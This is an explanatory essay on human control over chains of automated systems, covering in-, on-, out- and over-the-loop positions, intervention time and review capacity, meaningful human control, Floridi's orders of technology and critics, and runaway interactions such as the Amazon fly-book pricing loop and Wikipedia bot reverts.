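# Human control when automated systems respond to one another

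## What is the difference between in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop?

Human control over automated systems is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop machines that act without step-by-step instructions. This control has become harder to maintain because many automated systems now exchange input and output with one another, so several machines may act in a row before any person sees a result. Specialists describe a person's place in such an arrangement as in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop or, less often, over the loop.

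A supermarket's milk supply is an ordinary chain of this sort. The till records each carton sold. A stock program subtracts the sale from its count and sends an order to the wholesaler when the count falls below a threshold. The wholesaler's program accepts the order, reserves space on a lorry and adjusts the wholesale price to the day's demand. The supermarket's pricing program reads the new wholesale price and changes the electronic shelf label.

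The shop's manager could confirm each order before it goes out. She could let the orders go out, watch them on a screen and cancel a strange one before the lorry is loaded. She could set a maximum order and a maximum price once, then check the totals on Friday. Or nobody might look until ten pallets of milk arrive. The machines are the same in all four cases, but what happens when the manager is busy with something else is different.

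### Loops and feedback

Automation means handing a task to a machine so that a person no longer performs each step. Much of it works through control loops. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The loop depends on feedback, which occurs when a system's output changes the next input to that system or another. In this case, the heater warms the air that the thermostat then measures.

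The milk chain also has a feedback loop. A higher shelf price reduces sales, which leads to a smaller order, which lowers the wholesale price on which the shelf price is based. Shoppers take part in this loop but don't control it, since each of them only decides whether to buy milk. Being "in the loop" in the sense that matters for control means more than taking part, because it concerns a person's power over the machine's next action.

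### Four positions

The clearest way to tell the positions apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Position | The person's role | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Nothing happens |
| On the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | The action goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | Neither approves the action nor can stop it in time | The action goes ahead |
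| Over the loop | Sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews overall results | Each action goes ahead within the limits |

If a person in the loop does nothing, the action does not happen, whereas in every other position it goes ahead. A person is on the loop if she can still intervene to good effect, which requires both a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Otherwise, she is out of the loop for that action. A person over the loop cannot stop a single action either, but she controls the system by setting limits beforehand and making changes after reading the results. She may therefore be over the loop for the system as a whole while nobody is in or on the loop for any particular order of milk.

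In the loop is often the safest arrangement, because the machine cannot act when the person is distracted or absent. But blocking an action can also do harm. If the manager falls ill and nobody confirms the orders, the shelves go empty. When the machine's job is to prevent harm, such as a fraudulent payment, the harm may occur while the machine waits for approval.

### Where the terms come from

The idea of degrees between manual control and full automation goes back to undersea work. In the 1970s human divers were nearing the limits of safe depth, computers were becoming small and cheap, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer might divide control of remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation.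 These range from the person doing everything to the computer doing the whole job and determining whether to report anything to the person.

The most important step for this distinction is from level five to level six. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and tells the person early enough for her to stop it. If she does nothing, the action goes ahead at level six but not at level five. Later writers would describe the person at level five as in the loop and the person at level six as on the loop.

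One example is an arm that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing at the time. The operator stored a list of commands for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resisting force exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated the sequence. Otherwise, the nut had come free and the arm moved on. The operator did not approve the individual turns, but he could halt everything with a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick while the arm worked.

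According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, but its inventors had never meant it to. The scale describes arrangements, and a higher number is neither better nor worse.

Military planners then made the shorter phrases familiar. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, the planners expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Three years later Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the organisation produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave definitions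 of three classes:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch presented this as a division that people already often used, but refined it. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but had such limited supervision that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

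Official vocabularies divide these weapons differently. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of a 2012 US defence directive, which calls an on-the-loop weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and an out-of-the-loop weapon an "autonomous weapon system". The directive's second term also includes supervised weapons, so an official who uses it in the directive's sense may mean a weapon that a person is watching and can stop.

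The gap is wider in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) classed monitoring and supervisory control as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. An operator who watches a screen with a finger near the stop button is on the loop by a military planner's definition but out of it by Kaber and Endsley's. The philosopher Luciano Floridi applies the same vocabulary to whole chains of technology. Readers learn little from a sentence such as "humans remain in the loop" unless the writer says which action the human must approve and what happens if she doesn't.

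### One system, several positions

A single label is usually too coarse for a whole system, because people can hold different positions at different stages of the same job. Colonel Brandon Baker, then the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, gave an example in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He wanted to take the pilot out of the loop of flying one aircraft and put him on the loop of a fleet of small drones that could largely operate by themselves. A person would still make the decisions about air strikes, and so would remain in the loop for the use of weapons.

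The human's position can also change during a mission. In 2009, Air Force planners wanted commanders to set the degree of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase, much as they set rules of engagement for human crews.

Civilian organisations make similar splits. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence about their use of AI that writes text and computer code. One organisation let AI systems analyse and modernise old software autonomously, while people kept firm control of high-stakes decisions about its architecture. In another, AI wrote code and other AI reviewed it, while people handled the overall design. Nearly everyone interviewed described human-in-the-loop as the current default. Many expected a move to human-on-the-loop, which was still the exception in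 the spring of 2026. Nobody reported working in a way where people only set intentions and limits.

Bosch and colleagues count people as in the loop when they review AI output at defined points before action. That includes a programmer who reads a finished block of code before release, even if the AI took hundreds of unreviewed steps to write it. But she is in the loop only for the release, and is at best on the loop for those steps.

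Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend deliberately mixing the positions according to what is at stake. A lender might have managers over the loop to decide whether to deploy a system, staff on the loop to watch its daily work, and a person in the loop for every loan above a certain value or for vulnerable customers. They note that this layering is weak when nobody is sure who should pass a difficult case to whom. It also requires a decision about which cases are serious, and at high volume another program usually makes that decision.

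### Enough time to intervene

A person on the loop controls an action only if she can stop it before it does its damage. To do so she must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and carry the decision out. The condition for real supervision is therefore:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Time to harm runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when stopping would still help. The four human times together must fit within it. If each takes twenty seconds and time to harm is one minute, the supervisor is twenty seconds late, even though each step is quick enough on its own. Time to notice includes the wait until she next looks at the screen, which may be the longest part.

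Suppose the stock program orders 1,000 cartons of milk when it should have ordered 100 (the figures here are invented). The manager notices after twenty minutes, then needs ten to find out that the order is an error, five to decide what to do and five to reach the cancel page. The wholesaler loads its lorries an hour after an order arrives, so she stops the shipment with twenty minutes to spare. Then the wholesaler installs faster software and loads after thirty minutes. The manager still needs forty minutes to cancel an order, so she is now out of the loop, even though her screen, cancel button and habits haven't changed. Nobody at the supermarket decided this, and perhaps nobody there knows about it.

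The difficulty is extreme at military speeds. The Air Force planners described each decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and predicted that by 2047 technology could reduce the cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds. They also wanted people to monitor operations and be able to override the system instantaneously. These aims are only partly compatible, because a person needs about a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, which leaves no time to understand the situation. A machine with a cycle of one microsecond, a millionth of a second, would complete 200,000 cycles in that time. The override could still end the mission and prevent later strikes, but it would come too late to stop the decision that alarmed the supervisor.

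A late stop is still useful when damage builds up over many small actions, because it limits the total. But when a single action does all the damage, a supervisor who cannot act in time has no control over it, even if her job is to supervise. Designers can sometimes fix this by slowing the machine. If the wholesaler held every unusually large order for two hours, the manager would be back on the loop. The drawback is the delay, which competitors or enemies may not accept in their own systems.

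### More actions than people can check

Requiring approval avoids time pressure because the machine waits for a decision, but the volume of actions to review makes approval difficult. The number of reviewers an organisation needs is the actions per hour, times the share that people review, times the seconds per review, divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour.

If a payment service's software made 10,000 transfers an hour and a person spent thirty seconds reviewing each one, the service would need about 83 people working without a pause. Running day and night in three shifts would take about 250. Few businesses would hire that many people to review transfers they had automated.

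The usual remedy is a filter, a program that flags suspicious transfers and lets the rest through. If it flags 1%, people have to review only 100 an hour, which takes one reviewer fifty minutes. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 transfers each hour are harmful and that the filter catches 80% of those. The reviewer then sees 8 harmful transfers mixed with 92 harmless ones. The other 2 go through every hour, or 48 a day, however good the reviewer is, because no person sees them.

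In the ten minutes she has left each hour, she can check 20 of the 9,900 unflagged transfers at random. Two of the 9,900 are harmful, so she would find one about every 250 hours. Over a long period, this sampling can show managers how much the filter misses, but it will hardly ever stop a particular bad transfer.

An organisation with this arrangement can truthfully say that a person approves every suspicious payment, but that person is in the loop for only 1% of the transfers. People are on the loop for the other 99% if someone sets the filter's threshold and studies its misses, and out of the loop if no one does. The invented figures don't account for how well real reviewers judge the cases they do see, given tiredness and a tendency to trust the machine.

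Several practitioners told Bosch and colleagues that people had to check AI output, and that this work was growing faster than their capacity to do it. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it inherently impossible for people to approve every action an AI agent takes during a long task. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions toward a goal, without instructions for each step. They propose instead that people approve certain classes of action, with a queue for review and a record of what the agent did. They add that a monitor must be able to distinguish bad actions from merely unusual ones. For example, a filter that flags rare transfers may miss a fraud that looks routine.

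### Meaningful human control

Time and numbers establish whether a person could intervene, but not whether she would know what she was doing. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that attracted wide agreement partly because nobody had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

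They first argue that being in the loop is not enough for human control. A person may control one part of a process but not the morally important part. Or she may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. The machine waits for her approval in both cases, but that approval adds little control.

For a better account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that for people to be responsible for an act, it must come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may see an excellent reason to leave the house and still be unable to respond to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the means by which people decide and act, and require it to meet the same two conditions.

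**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This means that if the reasons or facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed accordingly. A system can get good results without meeting this requirement. One image classifier was very good at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

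**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. In the same way, when a driver too drunk to steer crashes, his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, which he made while sober.

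The same person needs to meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Although everyone has acted in good faith, no one both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use, so nobody meets the tracing condition and the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

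Neither condition mentions a person who approves each action. This is the main point of dispute with Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons, who hold that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can exercise control at a distance in space and time, through design, training and rules for use. They agree with the critics about the machines of their day, which they thought could not track the distinctions that the laws of war require. But they hold that a person over the loop could in principle have meaningful control even where a person in the loop, who presses the button, would have none.

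Darapaneni and colleagues make the tracking condition stricter than the original. In their version, a system fails if it runs by itself and allows intervention only in extreme cases. Under the original condition, a highly autonomous system passes if it responds to the right reasons, however rarely anyone intervenes. Darapaneni and colleagues' example for the tracing condition is closer to the original. A manager does not meet that condition just because the organisation names them as responsible, if they neither understand the system nor can change it.

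The theory's inventors acknowledge its limits. Having meaningful control over an act does not make the act good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is to blame. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about whether a given system passes. It is more useful as a set of questions for designers than as a way to measure control.

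The questions are still useful for chains of machines, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the tracking condition to hold however many programs and devices stand between a person and the final effect. Suppose a school buys 300 cartons of milk for a sports day, and a supermarket's stock program orders another 300 for each of the following days. The program responded to sales, not to the manager's reason for restocking, which was to have enough for her usual customers. Having her approve each order would not have fixed this if she didn't know about the sports day. Tracing is even harder, because the chain crosses from one company to another. The supermarket may employ someone who understands and answers for its stock program, and the wholesaler may employ someone who does the same for its pricing program, but there may be no one who understands the price that the two programs produce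 together.

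## Do technologies now respond to one another rather than to people?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi regards chains of machines like the supermarket's as a new stage in the history of technology. In *Technology's In-Betweeness*, a five-page journal letter, Floridi (2013) argued that machines increasingly use other machines, while people, who used to be the users, mostly enjoy the results. He expanded the argument in a book a year later. His classification of technologies is useful and largely sound, but its implications for human control are less clear.

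### Users, prompters and orders

Floridi observes that a technology stands between a user and something that invites or enables its use. A hat is between a person and the sunshine, and sandals are between her feet and the hot sand. The thing that invites or enables the use, such as the sunshine, had no standard name. Floridi called it the "affordance" in the letter, but that word has other technical meanings, so Floridi (2014) changed it to "prompter" in *The Fourth Revolution*.

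A technology's order depends on what is on either side of it:

- A **first-order** technology stands between a person and nature. An axe is between the woodcutter and the wood.
- A **second-order** technology stands between a person and another technology. A screwdriver is between the carpenter and the screw, and a key is between the resident and the lock.
- A **third-order** technology stands between two other technologies, one using it and one being acted on. A modem is between one computer and another.

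Barcodes are a sign of the third order because they are not meant for people to read. Floridi's other examples include driverless cars, very fast share trading, and heating that adapts to a household's habits.

He gives the engine a special place in the second order, because it supplies energy to other technologies and made the Industrial Revolution possible. It also made technologies depend on one another. Trains, for example, could not run without railways and coal. The computer has the same place in the third order. It processes data by itself and can therefore direct its own behaviour, which an engine cannot do.

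For Floridi, a technology's order depends on how it is used and not just on the object. A pair of scissors is first-order when a gardener cuts a rose stem, second-order when she cuts paper, and third-order when a factory robot cuts cloth with it. Koutamanis (2023) disagrees about the last case in *Technologies, Inbetweenness and Affordances*, a study of how designers can use the scheme. In his view, the robot is the third-order technology and the scissors' order does not change.

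Koutamanis seems to be right, and the correction matters for control because it directs attention to the machine that took the person's place. Another of his examples is the automatic gearbox, which changes gear in place of the driver. The driver is out of the loop for every gear change but still decides where the car goes and how fast. A person can evidently give up one operation to a third-order technology and keep control of the wider activity.

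### Why there is no fourth order

Floridi considers the three orders complete because any chain of technologies, however long, breaks down into groups of three, and each group belongs to one of the orders.

The milk chain, from the cashier to the shelf price, breaks down into these groups:

1. cashier, till, stock program (second-order)
2. till, stock program, wholesaler's program (third-order)
3. stock program, wholesaler's program, pricing program (third-order)

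Adding a fourth program would add another third-order group, but no new kind of group.

This works as a classification, and Koutamanis accepts it. But the list records only which machine is next to which, not how strongly or quickly one affects the next, which matters for controlling the chain. Two chains with identical groups could behave differently after a disturbance, with one settling down and the other swinging more and more widely. The absence of a fourth order therefore doesn't show that a long chain is as manageable as a short one.

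### From users to beneficiaries

In a third-order relation, a machine takes the user's place. Floridi concludes that the former users are "no longer in the loop, but at most on the loop", or are out of it altogether and benefit from the technology without necessarily knowing that it exists.

A purely technological relation has no person in the loop, almost by definition, because a person who had to approve a step would stand between the two machines. But Floridi's list of the remaining positions for people omits the person over the loop. For example, a supermarket manager who caps every order at 200 cartons is not using the stock program when it sends an order, but her cap still limits the order.

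The book adds the example of drones, which pilots fly with a stick and throttle and operators control with a mouse and keyboard. The person's position depends on whether the aircraft needs her click before it acts, and the equipment is a poor guide to that.

The book is more useful on why people may fail to notice what their machines are doing. Floridi argues that every technology has two sides, an interface facing the user and a protocol facing the prompter. A woodcutter with an axe has access to both, since she holds the handle and can sharpen the blade. A driver handles the pedals and the gear stick but usually leaves the engine's other connections to a mechanic. Two modems configure their connection without human involvement, through a process engineers call handshaking.

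Floridi thinks good design should make both faces of a third-order technology invisible in normal use. He also recognises the danger: "Being out of the loop could mean being out of control." Someone who can't see a process will probably take longer to notice a fault, and so may lose the chance to intervene. She may also depend on a specialist to repair it, and Floridi expects such specialists to become more powerful. But hiding a process doesn't necessarily make it harder to control, since a hidden process with a good alarm and an accessible off switch may be easier to control than a visible one with neither.

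Floridi uses "hyperhistory" for the stage at which relations among machines become necessary for development, innovation and welfare. He suggests that people may then depend on technologies that no longer depend on them. A world of mechanical engines would stop soon after the last human left, but he can conceive of a computational system that would keep running and even grow. His example, which he admits sounds futuristic, is self-assembling 3D printers that build a lunar colony from materials found on the Moon. Ordinary computer networks still need power stations, spare parts and people to install those parts, so for now people and technologies depend on each other.

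Finally, Floridi argues that once machines deal with machines, the closed loop creates a new space outside itself, such as cyberspace, where people increasingly live. He compares this to a great house in which servants used separate stairs and corridors. The family lived in rooms that the servants' hidden work made possible, and might know little about that work.

The comparison captures dependence and ignorance well, but it is weaker as an argument that people have lost control. The family took no part in roasting the meat, but it chose the menu and could dismiss the cook. Separate evidence is needed to show whether people have similar power over their machines.

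### Three claims in one slogan

The statement that technologies now respond to one another rather than to people can mean at least three things:

- **Machines trigger machines.** The output of one machine starts the action of another, with no person in between.
- **Machines no longer serve human purposes.** What they do is not what anyone wants.
- **People can no longer change what machines do.** Nobody can redirect, correct or stop them in time.

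Floridi's orders support the claim that machines trigger machines, but they don't establish either of the others, as his example of the Nest learning thermostat shows. A resident adjusts the Nest with a dial for about a week, and then it begins to set the temperature by itself. On a cold morning its sensor registers a drop, the thermostat sends a signal and the boiler fires without anyone approving it. Yet the house is warm when the resident gets up, as she wanted, and she can turn the dial if she finds it too warm.

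Suppose she then starts working nights. For the first few days, the thermostat heats the house while she is out and lets it cool when she is at home. The heating no longer serves anyone's purpose, but she can correct this with the dial. If instead her landlord locks the dial at 20 degrees, which happens to be the temperature she likes, the heating serves her purpose but she has no way to change it.

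Both failures can also occur when no machine triggers another. For example, a radiator with a seized valve may heat a room that nobody uses, and nobody in the house may be able to turn it off.

The connection between machines still matters because it can make the other problems more likely. A person who lit the boiler by hand would notice that the house was empty, and automating that step removes a chance to notice. Whether this leads to a loss of control depends on other facts about the particular system, such as whether it has a dial, how quickly it acts, and whether anyone is watching it.

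### How much activity runs between machines?

Web traffic offers some evidence of how often machines trigger other machines. According to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), bots, programs that visit websites automatically, produced 53% of the web traffic the company observed in 2025, and people produced the other 47%. Thales classed 40% of the traffic as bad bots, such as programs that try stolen passwords, and 13% as harmless ones, such as those search engines use to index pages.

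In Thales's ten-year series, the human share of traffic rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 and has fallen every year since. The recent fall is large, at 16 percentage points in six years, but Thales's description of human traffic as steadily declining fits only the period since 2019.

These figures don't cover the whole internet. Thales sells protection against bots, and sites that attract many bots have more reason to buy it, which may raise the automated share. But bots that pass for people may be counted as human, and Thales believes that much AI-driven traffic goes unidentified. Thales also reports that the number of AI-driven bot attacks it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day. According to a footnote, it expanded its coverage of AI bots during the year, so some of that increase may come from better detection.

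Even an exact count of automated traffic would not measure how much of the web runs without people, because a person may be at either end of an automated exchange. Of the AI traffic that Thales could detect, 85% came from crawlers, which gather data to train models. The other 15% came from fetchers, which retrieve pages in response to a user's prompt. When someone asks a chatbot about train times, one program requests the page and another supplies it, but the person who asked reads the answer.

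The same report casts some doubt on the two stronger claims. Bad bots serve the purposes of the thieves and ticket touts who run them, though those purposes conflict with other people's. Website owners also still have control, since rules that customers had defined for themselves blocked 11.9% of AI crawlers and 7% of AI fetchers. Thales blocked 17.2 trillion bot requests in 2025, or about 545,000 a second, so no person could have approved each block, but the customers who wrote those rules were over the loop.

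In high-frequency trading, programs scan several markets and buy and sell within fractions of a second. Floridi stated in a 2013 letter that it made up three quarters of all US share trading by volume. The letter gives no source for the figure, and the book repeats it unchanged. Market researchers' later estimates have mostly been lower, at roughly half.

That does not necessarily mean that such trading declined, because every trade has a buyer and a seller, and the result depends on how one counts them. Suppose high-frequency programs do half of all buying and half of all selling, and that buyers and sellers meet at random. The programs will be on both sides of 25% of trades, on one side of 50%, and on neither side of 25%. Researchers could correctly report either that the programs take part in 75% of trades or that they do 50% of the trading, but only 25% of trades are between two high-frequency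 programs.

High-frequency trading is also only one kind of computer trading. A pension fund may use a slower program to split a large order into small pieces and sell them over a day. The share of all trading done by programs is therefore higher than the high-frequency share. Machines clearly trigger other machines on a very large scale in both markets and web traffic, but neither Floridi's figure nor Thales' measures this precisely.

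### When ends follow means

The worry that machines stop serving human purposes is much older than these networks. In *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology is out of control, Winner (1977) described what he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to match the means available.

Langdon Winner thought that large technical systems rarely fit the usual view of tools, in which a person has a goal, chooses a suitable tool, uses it and judges the result by that goal. Most people encounter such a system at only one point, usually as consumers of what it produces, and take no part in setting its goals or choosing its design. Floridi's "beneficiaries" are in much the same position.

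One of Winner's examples is the computer-scored school test. The scoring machines could only register pencil marks in boxes, so the tests measured only what pupils could show in that way. Pupils spent much of their time practising for them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that if the College Board's basic tests didn't require writing, teachers wouldn't require it either. A test that people had chosen as a means of assessing education was beginning to determine what education was for. The example illustrates this more than it proves it, because Winner doesn't measure how far pupils' writing declined.

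Winner extends the argument to large organisations, which he treats as systems of machines and people. A large system depends on supplies, customers and laws that it does not control. Its managers try to reduce this uncertainty by planning, which works better if they control more of what the system depends on. They may buy suppliers, sign long contracts or influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. Eventually the organisation treats a goal set from outside, such as a new public demand, as another source of disruption and tries to shape it instead of serving it.

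He argued that the relationship between driver and car had become more complicated than that between a user and a tool. But he denied that technology had become completely separate from human wants, or that no one was driving.

Reverse adaptation does not require machines to trigger one another. Teachers and examiners decided what to teach and test. Suppose a local dairy sells better milk but can't receive electronic orders, so a supermarket manager stops buying from it. After a few years, she thinks of a good supplier as one whose software works with hers. This could happen even if she personally approved every carton. Putting a person back in the loop therefore does not solve the problem Winner describes.

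His argument has its own difficulty, because if people's ends have changed, the machines do serve the ends people now have. The manager may have lost sight of what makes a good supplier, or she may have learned that reliable deliveries matter more than she once thought. To call the change a loss, a critic needs some standard other than her present wishes. One possible standard is what she would choose if both kinds of supplier were equally easy to use, but counts of web traffic or trades can't establish that.

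### Who shapes technology, and who can change it?

A common reply to such arguments is that people and institutions also shape technology. Winner himself cites the economist Jacob Schmookler, who found that markets substantially influenced which inventions people developed. Winner accepts this but doubts that economic forces were always decisive.

Armin Grunwald makes this reply more forcefully in *The information society*, though he was responding to a later essay by Floridi on politics in digital societies, not to the argument about orders of technology. He objects to the common picture of digitalisation as a high-speed train that nobody can stop or steer, and calls it an ideology because it hides the people who make the decisions. Programs and devices come from particular companies, organisations and secret services, which have their own values and interests. Different decisions by companies,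 governments, markets and users would lead to different technologies. He also remarks that Floridi seldom mentions power, and then only political power.

To support this, Grunwald states that humans write every line of source code, which is no longer true because AI now writes code too. His argument still holds, however, because he also traces what machines produce back to the people who developed and programmed them. Floridi's reply, in *The Green and the Blue* (edited by Floridi and Noller, 2022), praises Grunwald's comments and explains what Floridi means by a mature information society, but does not address the point about the train.

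Grunwald's argument is more effective against the idea that technology follows a fixed course than against the claim that people can no longer change what machines do. The people who made a system could have made it differently, but it may since have become too costly or too widely used to replace. Even if its makers can still change it, the people who live with it may not be able to. Grunwald would probably agree, since he complains that a few global corporations make choices for everyone else and that citizens have little say.

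In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee first asks who "we" are. Humanity as a whole has never controlled anything, so the word must refer to a smaller group, perhaps engineers, investors or politicians. He then asks what "control" means. It might be like steering a car along a network of roads, or like steering while the roads change in response to each turn.

Lee rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every technology results from its designers' deliberate decisions. He thinks technology and people evolve together. Software engineers introduce variations, much as mutations do, and the surrounding culture determines which of them spread. He cites the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany. Boatbuilders copied the boats that came back, and badly made boats sank before anyone could copy them, so in a sense the sea designed the boats.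 Lee suggests that teenagers may have done more than software engineers to shape Facebook.

He says we are not losing control, because "we never had control". But he also thinks people can nudge the process, as gentle pushes can redirect a supertanker. He thinks laws that apply only to producers may achieve little, and that educating users may work just as well. He cites privacy laws, which have produced many pop-up notices and, he believes, little privacy. This is an engineer's impression, not a measured result. He is also doubtful about human approval, because a machine that influences the approver's judgement may in effect control the decision.

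Grunwald and Lee differ most over how much the decisions of technology's makers matter. Grunwald wants to identify the decision-makers and hold them to account, while Lee thinks even well-meaning decision-makers often couldn't control the outcome. They partly agree, though, because Grunwald includes markets and users among the influences on technology, and Lee accepts that individual creators play a role.

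Lee's conclusion also depends on a demanding idea of control, in which people direct the whole course of technology, something nobody has ever done. A person may control a particular machine without noticeably influencing which machines people build next. For example, the driver of a car with an automatic gearbox can stop at a red light, and a website owner can block a crawler.

His question about who "we" are also applies to small systems. The tenant with the locked dial cannot change her heating, but her landlord can. If the manufacturer can alter the thermostat's program over the internet, it may have more control than either of them, in that house and in every other house with the same device.

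## How can automated systems together produce a result nobody chose?

Machines in a chain may together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, even if each owner can change their own machine. This can happen in at least three ways. Feedback can enlarge a small change each time it passes around a loop. Many systems can respond to the same signal in the same way, so that actions that would be harmless alone do damage together. Programs that learn from their results can adjust to one another until they settle into a pattern that no programmer wrote. In all three cases, someone who checks each of a single machine's actions may find nothing wrong.

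### A $23.7 million book about flies

The biologist Michael Eisen wrote in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic, in the spring of 2011. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have had to buy profnath's copy first, so it had to charge more.

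Together, the two rules raised both prices by almost 27% a round. If profnath's price is P, bordeebook's becomes 1.270589 × P, and profnath's next price is 0.9983 × 1.270589 × P, or about 1.2684 × P. The loop's gain, the factor by which a change grows or shrinks each round, is therefore about 1.2684.

Eisen's observations fit these figures closely. Starting from $1,730,045.91, the multipliers give a bordeebook price of $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give a price within $100 of the 18 April peak. Nobody knows the starting price, but the climb from $100 would have taken ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684), or about 52 rounds. At one round a day, it would have begun in late February.

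Other multipliers would have behaved differently:

| Profnath's multiplier | Bordeebook's multiplier | Gain | $100 after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | about $125,000 |
| 0.9983 | 1.0017 | 1.0000 | $100 |
| 0.7870 | 1.270589 | 1.0000 | $100 |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.9966 | $90 |

To stop the rise, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27% to 0.17%, or profnath would have had to undercut by 21%. If the gain is below one, prices that depend only on each other fall towards zero, so at least one price must also depend on something outside the loop, such as the cost of the book. If profnath had charged $10 plus half of bordeebook's price, the gain would have been 0.64, and profnath's price would have settled at about $27 and bordeebook's at about $35, wherever they started.

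Anyone who looked at the page could see that something was wrong, and there was plenty of time to look, since a price starting at $100 would have taken ten rounds to pass $1,000. But a log that recorded only whether each new price followed the rule would have shown no errors. Neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". If profnath alone had set a maximum of $500, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $635, so a limit set by one owner would have been enough to control both programs. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody finally noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

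### Do Wikipedia's bots fight?

Feedback can also continue indefinitely without growing. If one program keeps adding a link and another keeps removing it, each edit triggers exactly one more, so the loop has a gain of one.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) looked for such loops on Wikipedia, where volunteers run bots that fix links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. They counted reverts (edits that restore an earlier version of an article) in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times.

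Bots make far more edits than people, so that comparison is less alarming than it sounds. On the English edition, only 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, compared with 7.9% of people's edits that reverted another person. But bots were more likely to revert back, which happened in 46% of the pairs of bots and 9% of the pairs of people. The exchanges were slow, with a typical gap of a month, and some lasted for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to help could keep undoing each other's edits, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

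Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that a revert is not necessarily a disagreement. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot, Xqbot, updated an old link to point to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the link back. The data record this as one bot undoing another's work, although each bot was updating the link to match a title that a person had changed.

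Geiger and Halfaker examined 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. In 94% of cases the reverted bot did not revert back, and half of the reverts came more than two months after the original edit. They sorted the reverts by type, using the summaries that bots leave with their edits and checking samples by hand. Repairs like the one above, and similar work on links between language editions, accounted for 95.8%. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

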